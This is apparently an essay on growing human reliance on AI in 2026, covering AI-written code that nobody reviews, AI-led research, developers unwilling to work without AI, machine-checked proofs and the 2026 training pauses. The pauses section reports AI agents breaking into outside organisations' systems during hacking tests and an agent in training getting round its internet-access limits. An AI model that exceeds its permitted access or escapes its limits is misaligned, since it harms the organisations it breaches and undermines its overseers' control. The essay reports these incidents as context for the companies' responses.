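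Tests of what AI can do help explain why adoption lags. Tawil reports that in one test of professional tasks that take people about seven hours on average, experts judged the work of a model released in March 2026 to be as good as or better than a person's 83 percent of the time. In another, the best model completed only about 4 percent of freelance projects that would take a person several days. Newer models would probably do better on both. But when AI can do many parts of a job and few whole projects, an employer still needs somebody to put the parts together.

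### Code that nobody reads

Software firms have gone furthest in giving work to AI, and one of them let outside researchers examine what happened. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked for twice as many pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reads before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

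The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers proposed an average of 44 changes in April 2026, up from 21 a month in early 2025, and by then AI had written about 90 percent of all changes. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was small and uncertain in code that predated 2022. The researchers regard the results as an upper bound for other firms, since this company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit its developers' spending on it.

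The number of developers also grew, and together they made 3.1 times as many changes as before, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 percent. These figures imply that people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many changes as before and commented on roughly 1.7 times as many.

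| For every 100 changes in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that no person looked at grew ninefold. AI reviewers took over this work, and the share of changes they checked rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

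Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. But these measures reflect only faults that somebody notices fairly soon. He and colleagues could not measure how hard the code would be to maintain in five years.

AI-written changes also took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, though they didn't go through more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code. Both studies suggest that AI-written code takes more of reviewers' time, which these firms are short of.

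If the company gave up AI tomorrow, its engineers could presumably still write code at their old pace, but they would have to maintain a lot of code that none of them had written and some that none of them had read. Giving up AI therefore becomes harder with every unread change, even if the engineers forget nothing. They could make it easier by reading the code later, but that would use up much of the time that AI had saved.

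### What the AI companies report about themselves

Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. This is plausible, since the figure was 90 percent at a company that He and colleagues studied. But the share of code Claude writes doesn't measure its share of the work. An engineer who spends a morning deciding what a program should do and then accepts 500 lines from Claude has still done much of the thinking.

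In September 2026 Anthropic published a figure that bears more directly on human relevance. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. That would be a very rapid increase, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and what counts as leading is a matter of judgement.

The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed required a person to step in. Both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead, and outsiders cannot easily check either claim. If the figures are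 accurate, researchers are still needed but do less of the research themselves.

### Developers who would rather not work without AI

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that AI made experienced programmers 19 percent slower in early 2025. It began a larger study that August, in which programmers listed tasks from their own projects and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) concluded that the results had become unreliable, mainly because more programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI.

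Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand, adding, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Another completed none of the tasks they had to do without AI.

This can make the study underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand, and AI would cut two of them to 1 hour and the other eight to 9 hours. AI would save 26 percent of the time overall, but if the programmer leaves out the two tasks that benefit most, the measured saving is only 10 percent. METR estimated a saving of 18 percent for programmers who had been in the first study and 4 percent for new recruits, but both estimates were compatible with no saving at all. METR thinks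 the true savings were probably larger.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some of the refusals may have been about money. The refusals are better evidence of reliance than of dependence, because the participants had a median of ten years' experience and had worked without AI until recently. They were unwilling to give it up for the pay on offer, as most people would be unwilling to wash their clothes by hand for a week. But if employers came to expect a task to be done in 2 hours, a programmer who needed 20 without AI could lose their job, much as the taxi driver's few lost minutes mattered once her employer planned around them.

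### Trusting a proof without understanding it

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, along with an account titled *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. At two weeks per manuscript, one specialist would need about thirty years to check them all. Many of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a computer language that lets a computer check the proof.

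To use Lean, somebody first writes the theorem in its exact notation. The author, human or AI, then supplies a proof detailed enough that every step follows by a fixed rule from a definition, an axiom or an earlier result. A small program, the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. This checking requires no insight, and a mathematician who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the author. Similarly, finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 is right, whoever suggested it.

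Mathematicians needed computers to help check some proofs even before AI could write them. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that the way grocers stack oranges is the densest possible. It relied on so much computer calculation that, after several years of review, the referees said they were only 99 percent certain it was correct. Hales and his colleagues then spent more than a decade turning it into a proof that a machine could check, and finished in 2014.

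A machine-checked proof gives more assurance than the scientist could get from spot-checking her assistant's summaries, because Lean's kernel checks every step. But people still have to make sure that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes and so no exceptions. An AI system could likewise prove a badly translated theorem that sounds impressive but applies to nothing. Checking the statement takes much less time than checking the proof, but it requires somebody who knows the subject.

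The kernel's check also doesn't show why a theorem is true or whether it matters. Mathematicians use the idea behind one proof to find others, and a correct proof of 50,000 lines may not give them a usable idea. They could still rely on the result, as engineers rely on theorems they have never seen proved. If this became normal, people could understand a smaller and smaller share of mathematics as it grew.

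Some of the manuscripts don't have Lean proofs, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI warned these could contain errors. Mathematicians will have to referee them in the usual way. Most other work also has to be reviewed without a formal proof, because nobody can state exactly what would make a contract fair or a hospital well run. Even at the software company, the AI reviewers could only give an opinion on whether a change was good.

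### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then stopped some of its work, which gives a little evidence about whether companies can give up AI once they rely on it. In August, Axios reported a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

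Anthropic's models breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. The company then halted external tests of hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

OpenAI's second pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got round the limits on its internet access. OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident of better safeguards. According to Reuters, it also shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for October.

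Much AI work continued despite the pauses. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about three weeks after describing its own pause, and Google announced a new model on 30 September. The pauses mainly affected models still in development, and customers apparently kept using those already on sale.

These events are evidence against the strongest version of the premise about competition, since two leading companies stopped valuable work while their rivals continued. But the companies chose what to stop, and most of the early pauses lasted only weeks. Delaying the next model is also much easier than withdrawing the current one, because a delay doesn't take away a service people already use.

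The ban on tool use comes closer to a real test, because it covered running the models as agents as well as training them. If OpenAI's researchers had been relying on those agents, they had to work without them or use weaker models. A record of how much slower they worked would be more informative than the pause itself. Even that record would come from a company whose staff built these systems and had worked without them only a year or two earlier.

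No government has tried switching off AI across a whole economy, including its hospitals, banks and offices. Only 22 percent of American firms report any use of AI, so a complete switch-off in 2026 would probably be expensive but bearable. It may not stay bearable, since the bookkeeping firm could also have gone back to working by hand in its first few years.
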